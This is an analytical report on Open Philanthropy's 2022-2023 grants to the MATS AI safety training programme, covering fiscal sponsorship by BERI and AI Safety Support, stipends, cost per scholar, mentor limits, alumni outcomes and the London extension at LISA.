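# Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to the MATS programme in Berkeley and London

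## The programme, the grants and the bodies that received them

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, trains new researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. It runs mostly in Berkeley, California. Each participant (a "scholar") does a research project under an established researcher (a "mentor"), and MATS arranges housing, office space and events. Between November 2022 and November 2023, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $8,629,049 in grants for three successive cohorts of scholars, and a further $245,000 for an extension in London. Nearly all of this money went to two charities with different roles, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Support, and none went directly to MATS.

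The programme began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students. SERI launched in May 2020 to work on global catastrophic risks, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The programme was therefore called SERI MATS until 2023. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith were its co-directors that year.

MATS cohorts have version numbers: 3.0 is Winter 2022-23, 4.0 is Summer 2023 and 5.0 is Winter 2023-24. A ".1" marks the extension that follows a cohort, so 3.1 is the third cohort's extension. The numbers appear in some grant titles, such as Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0*, while MATS tends to identify cohorts by season in its own write-ups.

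A cohort has a training phase, a research phase and an extension phase. Rocket, Gil, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe the fourth cohort in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*. In June, 69 people entered the training phase, which included a four-session course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Two mentors used this phase as a second round of selection, and 60 scholars went on to the research phase, the programme's core eight weeks of supervised work. For the next cohort, discussion groups on strategy mostly replaced the training phase, and only scholars mentored by Neel Nanda had a month of remote training first. After the research phase, some scholars continue for about four months in the extension phase, by default in London.

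### Why the money went through other bodies

A programme without an incorporated body behind it cannot hold a bank account, sign a lease, employ staff or take a charitable grant in its own name. In the United States, such programmes usually rely on a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations, keeps the books and pays the bills on their behalf. BERI did this for MATS until 2024, as MATS's *Financial Transparency* confirms. MATS also lists a 2023 tax filing for its own company, MATS Research Inc., so the company apparently existed legally before BERI stepped back. But the filing is a form 990-N, the short return for charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less, and most of the programme's money was still at BERI.

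Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and it gives free services to university groups that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's long-term survival. *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* describes BERI taking on tasks that are "difficult or impossible to accomplish through existing university administration channels". This seems to have made it a natural host for a Stanford group that wanted to house several dozen researchers in Berkeley. BERI's full-time core staff grew from one person to two during 2023, and more than half of its spending that year went on MATS.

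Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024)) selects and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both organisations publish the same grants, so adding their databases together would count the money twice. For example, Open Philanthropy's entry for BERI's third-cohort grant and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* list the same amount and have nearly identical wording. The money may also pass through another organisation before reaching the recipient. MATS lists its 2024 money from Open Philanthropy as arriving via the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for donors.

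### The grants

Open Philanthropy tied most of the grants to a named cohort. It described both November 2022 awards, BERI's and the three grants in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, as support for the third cohort, and both June 2023 awards as support for the fourth. In November 2023, AI Safety Support received a grant for the Winter 2023-24 programme, whose date comes from Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)*. BERI's grant, in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, was for MATS in general. Counting it towards the fifth cohort is a fairly safe inference, since Open Philanthropy's next round was for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a grant to a London AI company for the third cohort's extension.

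| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Grant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support (three grants) | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London-based extension of the third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort | Good Ventures |
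| June 2023 | AI Safety Support (three grants) | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | BERI (two grants) | $2,641,368 | The MATS programme, no cohort named | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023-24 programme | Open Philanthropy |

Excluding Conjecture, the awards total $3,585,268 for November 2022, $1,669,782 for June 2023 and $3,373,999 for November 2023. The total fell by 53% and then rose to within 6% of its November 2022 level. BERI received $5,117,578 across the three rounds, or 59%, so anyone who looks up only BERI's grants will miss $3.5 million. BERI's share went from 57% to 26% to 78%, while AI Safety Support's grants fell each round.

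These sums were larger than the programme's earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's main grant for the first cohort was $195,000. After a revision in January 2023, it put its main grant for the second cohort at $1,008,127. Even the reduced funding for the fourth cohort was about two-thirds more than the second cohort's grant.

Open Philanthropy often awarded grants in a different year from the work they funded, so the 2023 total depends on which date is used. Grants awarded in 2023, including Conjecture's, total $5,288,781. That figure includes the November 2023 funding for a cohort that did most of its work in 2024, but excludes the third cohort's main grants, which were awarded in November 2022 for research in early 2023. Funding for the scholars who worked in 2023, in the third and fourth cohorts and the London extension, totals $5,500,050. The two totals are easy to confuse because they differ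 by only about 4%, but just $1,914,782 is counted in both.

### Stipends from one charity, running costs from the other

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, written by the programme's staff, states that scholars got no money directly from MATS, apart from office and housing support and refunds for travel and computing. AI Safety Support offered stipends instead, as grants to people who completed the programme. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from 2024, says that "MATS itself cannot provide any funding" and advises scholars to treat the stipend as a private grant from AI Safety Support for tax purposes.

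MATS did not explain this split, but immigration rules are one plausible reason. MATS pointed foreign scholars towards B-1 visitor visas or the visa waiver scheme, which generally do not allow visitors to take a salary from an American source. AI Safety Support is an Australian charity, as MATS notes on its home page, and a grant from abroad for independent research would raise fewer questions than a wage from BERI. This is a guess based on the rules, and the actual reason could have been more mundane.

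The amounts for the fifth cohort fit the division of labour well. According to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, each scholar would receive $12,000 from AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's $732,631 would pay for 61 stipends of that size, and 63 scholars took part.

The fourth cohort's figures are harder to match. At $40 an hour for eight 40-hour weeks, a scholar would have earned $12,800, so stipends for 60 scholars would have come to $768,000. AI Safety Support received $1,240,840. The other $470,000 or so might have gone on the training phase, the extension or overheads, but Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown. MATS and AI Safety Support cut the hourly rate to $30 for the winter, but a $12,000 stipend at that rate implies ten weeks instead of eight, so each scholar's stipend fell by only $800. The lower rate therefore can't explain much of the drop in AI Safety Support's grant that November.

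BERI's tax return for 2023, which Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces, partly shows what BERI paid for. BERI spent $3,722,621 on MATS that year, out of total spending of $6,952,488. It employed both co-directors of MATS, whose pay and benefits came to roughly $299,000 combined. BERI did not itemise the rest of its MATS spending. Across all its projects, it spent $1,573,815 on travel, $434,406 on premises and $244,462 on conferences and meetings. One would expect a residential programme to have such costs, but these figures also include BERI's university work.

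The $3.7 million includes $541,552 that BERI gave as grants under the MATS heading. BERI's grants to American recipients across all its projects totalled only $228,976, so at least $312,576 of the MATS grants must have gone abroad. Nearly all of BERI's foreign grants that year went to Europe, which would fit the London extension phase. BERI may have paid some scholars or partner organisations there itself, but the return does not identify them.

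BERI also spent well over the $2,476,210 on MATS in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given it for the third and fourth cohorts. It had probably spent some of the third cohort's money before 2023, which would widen the gap. BERI must have drawn on other donors, older balances or the first of the November 2023 money.

### The fall of June 2023

Most of the drop in June 2023 was in BERI's grant, which shrank by 79%, while AI Safety Support's shrank by 19%. Open Philanthropy gave a purpose in its entries for the two sets of grants but did not explain the amounts, and the reason for the drop is undocumented.

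The most obvious possible cause is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the same causes. FTX failed in November 2022, and that month Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments, its term for grants meant to improve the far future, including work on AI risk. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The post quoted an earlier warning that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its bar for funding, and might give "smaller amounts of money to projects we previously would have supported more generously". The warning cited the fall in Meta's share price and the growth of the longtermist community, as well as the larger number of projects now looking for money.

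That statement is about longtermist grants in general, though it resembles what happened to MATS five months later. The timing also makes it an awkward explanation. Open Philanthropy awarded the third cohort's grants, the largest round of the three, in the same month as the pause, which had exceptions for urgent requests and existing commitments. It then doubled its support again by November 2023. A higher bar may well have played a part in June, but nothing links it to this grant.

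BERI may still have had money left from the third cohort. It started 2023 with $5,075,587 in donor-restricted funds across all its projects. But MATS's staff wrote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that they were unlikely to save much for a later cohort when the same money could pay for another scholar in the next one. They also described the programme as short of funds in both seasons. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* states that money limited the number of scholars that summer, so the grant does not seem to have been smaller because MATS needed less.

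MATS wrote that its funding depended partly on "funders’ enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". That enthusiasm is unlikely to have dropped suddenly, since ten of the 15 summer mentors had returned from the winter before. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy classed its grants to both recipients under risks from advanced AI. In June 2023 it classed BERI's grant the same way, but put AI Safety Support's under building up the community that works on global catastrophic risks. If different staff decided the two amounts, that might explain why one fell so much further than the other, though not why both fell.

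### MATS Research takes BERI's place

BERI stopped receiving the grants in 2024. Open Philanthropy's next round covered two cohorts. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants totalling $2,381,609 in May 2024, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records another two, dated June, totalling $3,382,029. MATS Research was the programme's own company, by then operating as an independent charity. The round averaged about $2.9 million a cohort, somewhat less than in November 2023. MATS Research received its share in two instalments, $3,000,000 on 11 June and $382,029 on 15 November, so the date of an award is only a rough guide to when the programme received the money.

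BERI also transferred money it was holding to the new company. MATS lists four transfers from BERI between January and June 2024, totalling $1,500,000, and another of $450,000 in March 2025. BERI's figure for 2024, in the tax return that Siviq reproduces, is slightly higher at $1,521,400. BERI also spent about $1.7 million on MATS directly that year, presumably much of it on the winter cohort. The transfers may include some of Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grant money, which would then have helped pay for a cohort later than the fifth. MATS's list does not identify the original donors.

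AI Safety Support continued to provide the stipends, offering $12,000 to each scholar who completed the Summer 2024 programme. It received 41% of the two-cohort round, almost exactly its share of the previous three rounds.

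## How many scholars and mentors the money supported, and at what cost

MATS nearly doubled in size with its third cohort, then barely grew over the next two. The second cohort had 31 scholars and seven mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*), and the third had 58 scholars and 17 mentors (MATS, *Winter 2023*). Open Philanthropy more than halved its grants for the fourth cohort, but the number of scholars still rose to 60. When the grants doubled in November 2023, the number rose to 63.

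| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – |
| 3.0, Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | – |
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 23 | 429 |

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* first gives a figure of 20 mentors but later lists 23 by name, so the higher number is safer. The lower one may count mentors who shared a group of scholars as one. On Manifund, a website where projects raise money from donors, MATS gave its earlier size as 30 scholars and five mentors, slightly below the Summer 2022 figures.

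In October 2023, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* put the total number of scholars since late 2021 at 155. The cohorts from Summer 2022 to Summer 2023 included 149 of them. That leaves six for the first cohort, which is consistent with its small size.

### What a scholar cost

Open Philanthropy's grants for Summer 2023 came to about $27,800 for each of the 60 scholars. MATS estimated that the whole programme cost about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time. At that rate, 60 scholars would cost $2.1 million, about $430,000 more than Open Philanthropy gave for the cohort. Other donors or leftover money must have covered the difference and the staff costs.

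The marginal cost, meaning the cost of adding one more scholar, was much lower. MATS reported that donations through Manifund had paid for 8.5 extra scholars in Winter 2023-24 at $22,400 each. It expected each extra scholar to cost $24,400 the following summer. The winter stipend was $12,000, which left about $10,400 for housing, food, travel and other costs. MATS did not itemise this amount, but an extra scholar presumably didn't require another staff member or another office.

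The marginal cost is the right figure for a donor who wants to add a place to an existing cohort, but it leaves out staff pay, so it can't be used to judge whether the whole programme is worth its money. BERI spent $3.72 million on MATS in 2023, and AI Safety Support had received $2.78 million for the third and fourth cohorts. Together that comes to about $55,000 for each of the 118 scholars, roughly two and a half times the marginal cost. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be a good deal lower, because BERI's spending included some work on other cohorts and extensions, and AI Safety Support may not have spent all its money in 2023.

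Dividing the November 2023 grants by the number of scholars doesn't give a reliable cost per scholar. The result is $53,600 for each of the fifth cohort's 63 scholars, almost twice the figure for the fourth cohort. But MATS wrote on Manifund that it had recently received an Open Philanthropy grant, which it did not name, for 12 months of "runway costs" (the money an organisation needs to keep going), and that this grant did not cover another cohort.

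This grant was very likely one of the two that BERI received in November 2023, the only grants in the three rounds that named no cohort. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* describes the 2024 round as following the November 2023 support, so there was probably no other support in between. Open Philanthropy published only the combined total for BERI's two grants, $2,641,368.

The size is also about right. At $35,000 each, 63 scholars would cost $2.2 million. AI Safety Support's $732,631 would cover part of that, so BERI would have needed about $1.47 million for the rest, leaving $1.17 million for running costs. For MATS's eight full-time staff, that would be about $146,000 per person, close to what BERI paid each co-director in salary and benefits in 2023. But other donors also paid for some of the winter places, so this is only a plausibility check.

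### The stipend cut

At $30 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks, stipends for 63 scholars come to $756,000, slightly more than the November grant to AI Safety Support. This is an estimate from the advertised rate, not a published budget, and it excludes stipends for the 24 people in Neel Nanda's month of remote training, which would have added $115,200 at $4,800 each. If everyone took the full amount, AI Safety Support needed about $139,000 from other sources to cover the stipends.

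Training stipends may also explain most of the roughly $470,000 left over in the summer. SERI MATS told applicants that people who completed the online training had historically received $6,000, which would come to $414,000 for 69 trainees. If AI Safety Support instead paid the summer rate of $40 an hour for the 100 hours of training, the total would be $276,000.

The hourly rate had already fallen once before the winter cut. For the third cohort, SERI MATS advertised $16,000 for eight 40-hour weeks, or $50 an hour, compared with $40 in Summer 2023. (In a later analysis, MATS gave the summer stipend as $4,800 a month, but that is the $30 rate and looks like a slip.)

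MATS based the cut to $30 an hour on a survey of its alumni. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that the average minimum rate respondents would have accepted was $13.50, and that 35% would have taken part for nothing. Among the rest, the average minimum was $21.79. A rate of $30 would have been enough for 85% of all respondents. Alumni who gave low figures mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the free housing and food.

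The survey covered only people who had accepted the old stipend and already knew what the programme was like, so it missed anyone who had turned MATS down over money. MATS acknowledged this and correctly replied that the same problem would arise at any stipend, but that means such a survey can't show when a stipend has become too low. Application numbers are better evidence. They fell by only 7% that winter, from 461 to 429, and MATS then had 1,220 applicants for Summer 2024, when the stipend was still $12,000. MATS evidently still had plenty of applicants after the cut, though a few people with well-paid alternatives may have stayed away, including one MATS knew of.

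According to MATS, the lower rate let it take about 18 more scholars than a rate of $40 an hour, which would have meant stipends of $16,000 for a ten-week programme. AI Safety Support's grant would have paid for only 45 stipends of that size, 18 fewer than the 63 scholars who took part. The estimate therefore seems to treat the stipend as the only cost of a place. If each place cost $22,400 in total at the lower rate, it would have cost $26,400 at the higher one, and the money for 63 places would have paid for only 53, a difference of about ten scholars. Which estimate is right depends on whether MATS could move money between stipends and other costs. Perhaps it couldn't, because two charities held separate grants.

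### Mentor time or money

According to MATS, money limited the number of scholars in both Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24. In the winter, its mentors wanted more scholars than it could afford. However, MATS has described mentor time as its "limiting constraint", and used this to justify a demanding application process. It would rather reject a strong applicant than let a weak one take up a mentor's time.

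Each MATS mentor named a maximum number of scholars. The programme's executives then decided how many each mentor would get, up to that maximum, based on how much they thought one more scholar would add under that mentor. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might add more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

Money, rather than mentor time, limited the number of places. Donations paid for 8.5 additional places, and the stipend cut allowed more. The lack of money also used up mentor time. MATS hired a company to test applicants' programming but could afford tests for only 20-32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to go through the applications by hand to choose who would take one.

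In the winter survey, 95% of mentors said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Mentors were also scarce. MATS turned away only about two people who offered to mentor in Summer 2023, so a much larger grant would probably have paid for more scholars than the mentors were willing to take. MATS did not publish the mentors' maximums, so it's unclear how many more scholars they would have taken.

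The number of mentors has since grown faster than the number of scholars. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 scholars and 57 mentors, chosen from 115 prospective mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 scholars and 100 mentors. The ratio of scholars to mentors fell from four in Summer 2023 to about 1.2 in Summer 2026. A few of the new mentors were former scholars. Jessica Rumbelow, from the Summer 2022 cohort, and Jesse Hoogland, from the next, were both mentoring by Winter 2023-24.

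### The argument over growth

Paying for more places makes sense only if the applicants who just miss out are good enough. MATS called them "generally quite talented". Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find a better alternative. Some applicants with perfect scores on the programming test did not get in.

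One objection to a larger cohort is that it means weaker selection, and some of MATS's beliefs support this. MATS thinks that most of its impact comes from a small number of exceptional scholars. If mentors can recognise those scholars, they already have places, and an extra $22,400 pays for someone with much less to offer than the average scholar. After Summer 2023, MATS also wrote that some of that cohort would probably not do enough useful research to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified them. This seems to be a reason to improve selection before expanding the cohort.

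But mentors may not be able to recognise exceptional people in advance. In the winter, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% between mentors, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which mentor they applied to. The programme can also grow without lowering its standards if applications grow faster. MATS expected to accept 3-5% of applicants for Summer 2024, compared with 15% in each of the two previous cohorts.

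MATS also has to improve on what the scholars would have done otherwise. At the start of the winter programme, 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, 13% that they might have done it with a mentor, and 21% that they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Those who would have had a mentor anyway presumably gained less from MATS. Kidd argued that the realistic alternative for most junior researchers was to find a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. That seems fair for those who might have worked alone, but less convincing for the mentors, some of whom would have mentored in another programme if MATS had not existed.

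Critics worried that this kind of growth produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. In a 2023 reply, MATS pointed to three alumni who had started teams or organisations that hired others, and predicted that more employers and funders would arrive. It also argued that alumni who went back to universities or industry still counted as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills that would get them hired later, a standard so broad that it is hard to see what would count as a failure.

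The later evidence partly supports the critics. Scholars in the winter cohort were more likely to see funding as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start, and over 60% saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. The organisations were therefore extremely selective, and promising candidates could not get in. This shortage is a reason to train people who can eventually supervise, but in the meantime more junior researchers compete for the same few openings.

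Another worry is that MATS trains people who go on to do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS replied that most of its scholars were already graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would have worked on AI anyway. It recruited mainly through AI safety groups, asked applicants hard questions about safety, and paid less than an industry internship. It also claimed that adding one typical scholar to safety work would offset the harm of adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, so a cohort would do more good than harm even if one to five of its members went into capabilities research.

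MATS gave reasons for that ratio but no data. Its conclusion can hold even if the true ratio is much worse. Suppose that five scholars out of 60 go into capabilities and the other 55 into safety. Each of the five would have to do more harm than 11 safety researchers do good for the cohort to be harmful on net. But many of the 55 would have worked on safety without MATS. If the programme made the difference for only ten of them, that threshold falls from 11 to two. The argument therefore depends less on the value of a typical capabilities researcher than on how many people MATS diverts in each direction, which nobody has measured.

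Critics also feared that a large influx of newcomers would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. The concern matters more because MATS had about 60 scholars at a time in a field it estimated at around 500 technical researchers. MATS replied that scholars spent far more time with each other than with their mentors, and had to write a plan explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help. Several had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

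### What the scholars did next

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) responded. The survey did not cover the fifth cohort. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. If none of the non-respondents were doing either, the combined share among all alumni of those four cohorts would be about 36%. The true share is probably between that and the 78% found among respondents.

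About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS reported that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Because this figure combines two very different answers, it does not show how many people were fairly confident. A few alumni reported drawbacks, such as losing time they could have spent improving their engineering skills. One said the experience had left them feeling out of place in the field and less involved in it.

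One respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni from the same cohorts, because two had responded too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

A survey from the third quarter of 2025 also covers the fifth cohort. MATS received 123 responses across all its cohorts and grouped respondents by the latest cohort they had attended. Ten were in the fourth cohort, six in the fifth and four in the fifth cohort's extension. Nine of the ten and five of the six reported working at an AI safety organisation. Eight of the ten and three of the six also appeared under leading AI companies, so the categories overlap, and the results do not separate safety teams from the rest of those companies. Seven of the ten and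 all of the six had published something since MATS. With only six respondents from the fifth cohort, one different answer would change a result by 17 percentage points.

MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond and advised treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. Neither survey included rejected applicants, of whom there were 366 in Winter 2023-24 alone. Those who narrowly missed a place would be the most natural comparison group. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

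## The extension phase and the move to London

In the four-month extension phase, scholars keep their mentors but see them less often, and they have fewer events and deadlines. MATS expects them to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, and to plan their careers.

Almost all the scholars who took part in spring 2024 wanted to continue because their research had only just gained momentum when the main programme ended. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could easily judge. One of them, Sara Price, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS".

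Two months is also a short time to judge who is promising. MATS's staff wrote that it was difficult to evaluate a scholar's research and career until three to twelve months after the programme. Early results can mislead, since a scholar whose mentor supplies a ready-made project may publish quickly without learning how to choose one. Other mentors told their scholars to change direction often and worry less about output. Four months with less help should be a better test of whether a scholar can do independent research.

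### Why London

Immigration rules were one reason for the move to London. Scholars who enter the United States under the visa waiver scheme can stay for at most 90 days. The Winter 2023-24 research phase took 68 days, which would have left them about three weeks for a four-month extension. A B-1 visa allows up to 180 days, but an unbroken stay from the start of the research phase on 8 January to the end of the extension on 25 July would have been longer than that. According to MATS, scholars could get a visa in Britain for up to six months of independent research.

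MATS also described London as the largest centre of AI safety work outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and some mentors worked in time zones closer to Britain's. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the founding team of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), wrote that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had many researchers and engineers who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family.

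Their other main argument was the British government's interest in AI safety, as shown by its AI safety summit and its AI Safety Institute. Both date from November 2023, a year after Open Philanthropy first paid for a London extension, and OpenAI announced its London office only in June 2023, so these are better reasons for staying in London than for having chosen it.

### From Conjecture to LISA

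The London money went first to Conjecture, an AI safety company, and then to LISA, a shared office.

| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | Office space and operations for a London extension |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | Third cohort's extension |
| Probably mid-2023 | LISA | £640,000 ($821,248) | Coworking space, over two years |
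| Probably November 2023 | LISA | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | LISA | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| March 2025 | LISA | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |

Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* describes the first grant as support for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. This was almost certainly the second cohort, because the third began its research phase only in early 2023. With the April 2023 grant, Conjecture received $702,380 for MATS extensions. Open Philanthropy also gave it $223,569 for ARENA, a training programme for engineers who want to work on AI safety.

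LISA opened in September 2023, in time for the fourth cohort's extension, which began on the 18th. ARENA moved in too, so LISA hosted both programmes that Open Philanthropy had supported through Conjecture.

The dates of the first two LISA grants are inferred. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* dates the £563,600 grant to July 2024, and Open Philanthropy described that grant as following support in November 2023. The November support was presumably Open Philanthropy's general-purpose grant of $237,000. The £640,000 grant probably came a few months earlier, because Open Philanthropy converted it at about $1.28 to the pound, a rate that sterling reached in the summer of 2023 but not that November. Sterling reached that rate again in early 2024, but the July 2024 description would presumably have listed a grant from then as the most recent support.

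### Why LISA's grants are not simply MATS money

LISA's four grants total about $3.44 million, nearly five times what Conjecture received for the extensions. Counting them all as MATS's would greatly overstate MATS's funding, because MATS was only one of LISA's users. Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact had space there, and ARENA and other training programmes ran cohorts there. Independent researchers also used the space, as did remote workers from universities and companies, including Conjecture.

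LISA let a few short-term visitors in free but charged long-term residents at varying rates. It invoiced extension scholars individually, which MATS said made extra work for everyone. Many scholars presumably paid from their own research grants, so LISA's funders and the scholar's funders could each cover part of the cost of a desk in London. Open Philanthropy's grants helped the extension, but there is no published figure for MATS's share.

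Kidd and Smith, the co-directors of MATS, were nonetheless closely involved in LISA. Both were on its founding team and were directors of its legal entity, Safe AI London Ltd (company number 14942848).

That company may originally have been MATS's own London branch. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists its incorporation on 19 June 2023 and a change of name on 24 October, about a month after LISA opened. Neither that entry nor Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a profile drawn from company filings, includes the earlier name. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed a grant to "MATS London Ltd" in the second half of that year, with BERI as the receiving charity. The timing and the directors make it very likely that this was the same company under its original name. The certificate of the name change would show whether it was.

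### Getting into the extension

In autumn 2023, 33 of the fourth cohort's 60 scholars applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 25. Sixteen worked at LISA, seven remotely, and two at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. MATS later gave the total as 26, so one more person may have joined after the first count.

MATS's executives mainly considered three things:

- whether the scholar's mentor endorsed them
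- the grade for the research plan that every scholar wrote halfway through the main programme
- whether the scholar had secured outside funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects.

One staff member and seven alumni graded the summer's plans, and the average was 74 out of 100. Scholars lost the most points when explaining which danger they were addressing and how their work would reduce it. They did better on the practical plan. The grades were an uneven measure of ability, because some scholars already had funding or did not intend to apply, and so put little effort into the plan. Some mentors also told their scholars to put their research first.

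MATS valued outside funding because it showed that someone else had assessed the research, but that assessment was not fully independent. Many scholars reused parts of their research plans when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and MATS designed the winter version of the plan around the fund's application. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, also held workshops for scholars on how the fund made decisions. So MATS's graders and the fund were often judging much the same material. When the outside funding came from Open Philanthropy, the assessor also funded MATS itself.

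There is still a good argument for the requirement. Scholars who want to do independent research will eventually need to raise money, and the workshops and the redesigned plan seem to have helped. At the start of the winter programme, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

After the winter programme, 42 scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for extension funding, and it funded 30 of them (71%). Another five already had grants they could use, bringing the number with funding to 35. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for the extension. The funded and accepted groups may not match exactly, but outside funders seem to have had a large influence on who could continue.

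### The research management trial

MATS used the autumn 2023 extension to test a different way of supporting scholars. Until then, its Scholar Support team had offered optional coaching on matters such as productivity, planning and communication. The coaches did not usually meet mentors. Two scholars with the same mentor might also see different coaches, which made it hard to notice problems they shared.

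For the trial, MATS's London coordinator worked with Ethan Perez, a mentor and Anthropic researcher. The coordinator held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's scholars, asked about their research, and summarised the answers in a weekly report to Perez. The trial exceeded MATS's expectations, and "research management" mostly replaced Scholar Support in the main programme that winter. Of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

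The ratings from scholars do not show much improvement over the old service.

| Scholars' rating | Scholar Support, Summer 2023 | Research management, Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 |
| Median productive hours gained | 8 in 8 weeks | 10 in 10 weeks |
| Median grant worth as much as the meetings | $750 | $1,000 |

The median scholar gained about one productive hour a week under either system. The comparison is imperfect because the two cohorts were different, but it gives scholars themselves little reason to prefer the new system.

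The benefit for mentors is clearer, since the old service was not meant to help them manage projects. The median mentor who answered valued research management at $3,000 and thought it had increased what they accomplished by 10%. Mentors all agreed they could have provided some of this help themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time.

Reports to mentors also gave scholars a reason to hide problems, because mentors help decide who continues. MATS had therefore kept Scholar Support confidential, but later decided that strict confidentiality meant losing too many benefits. It planned to share information only with the scholar's consent, which should limit the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

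One reader of MATS's report also said that scholars should learn to write these updates themselves, because researchers need to communicate well with their supervisors. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill was important but said that scholars already had very little time in a ten-week programme. The argument for a research manager is stronger in the extension, when mentors are less available. Partly for that reason, scholars in spring 2024 found the service more helpful than they had in the main programme.

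### What the larger extension produced

The extension grew to 36 scholars in spring 2024, but the number working at LISA in London stayed at about 16, the same as in autumn. MATS had expected 56% of the scholars, or about 20 people, to work there, and about 45% did. Just as many worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons, and 11% worked at FAR Labs.

Some scholars signed up for the LISA office but rarely used it. In London, 58% of scholars worked there regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly at all. Some scholars in the extension felt isolated or missed the energy of the main programme, and a shared office can help only those who use it.

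MATS added a second full-time staff member in London for the spring, when research management became available to every scholar. It also started weekly short talks at LISA and arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London office, where scholars could discuss their projects with safety researchers.

About 75% of the spring scholars published their research as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS gave two different accounts of how many had produced a peer-reviewed paper. One said 57% of the whole cohort, and the other said 57% of those who had published something, or about 43% of the cohort. Either would be a respectable result for people who were mostly new to the field.

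It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to the extension. MATS had chosen scholars with supportive mentors, good plans and, in most cases, outside grants. Many of them would probably have published something if they had gone home and kept working on the same grant. A fairer test would compare them with funded scholars who did not join the extension, but MATS published no such comparison.

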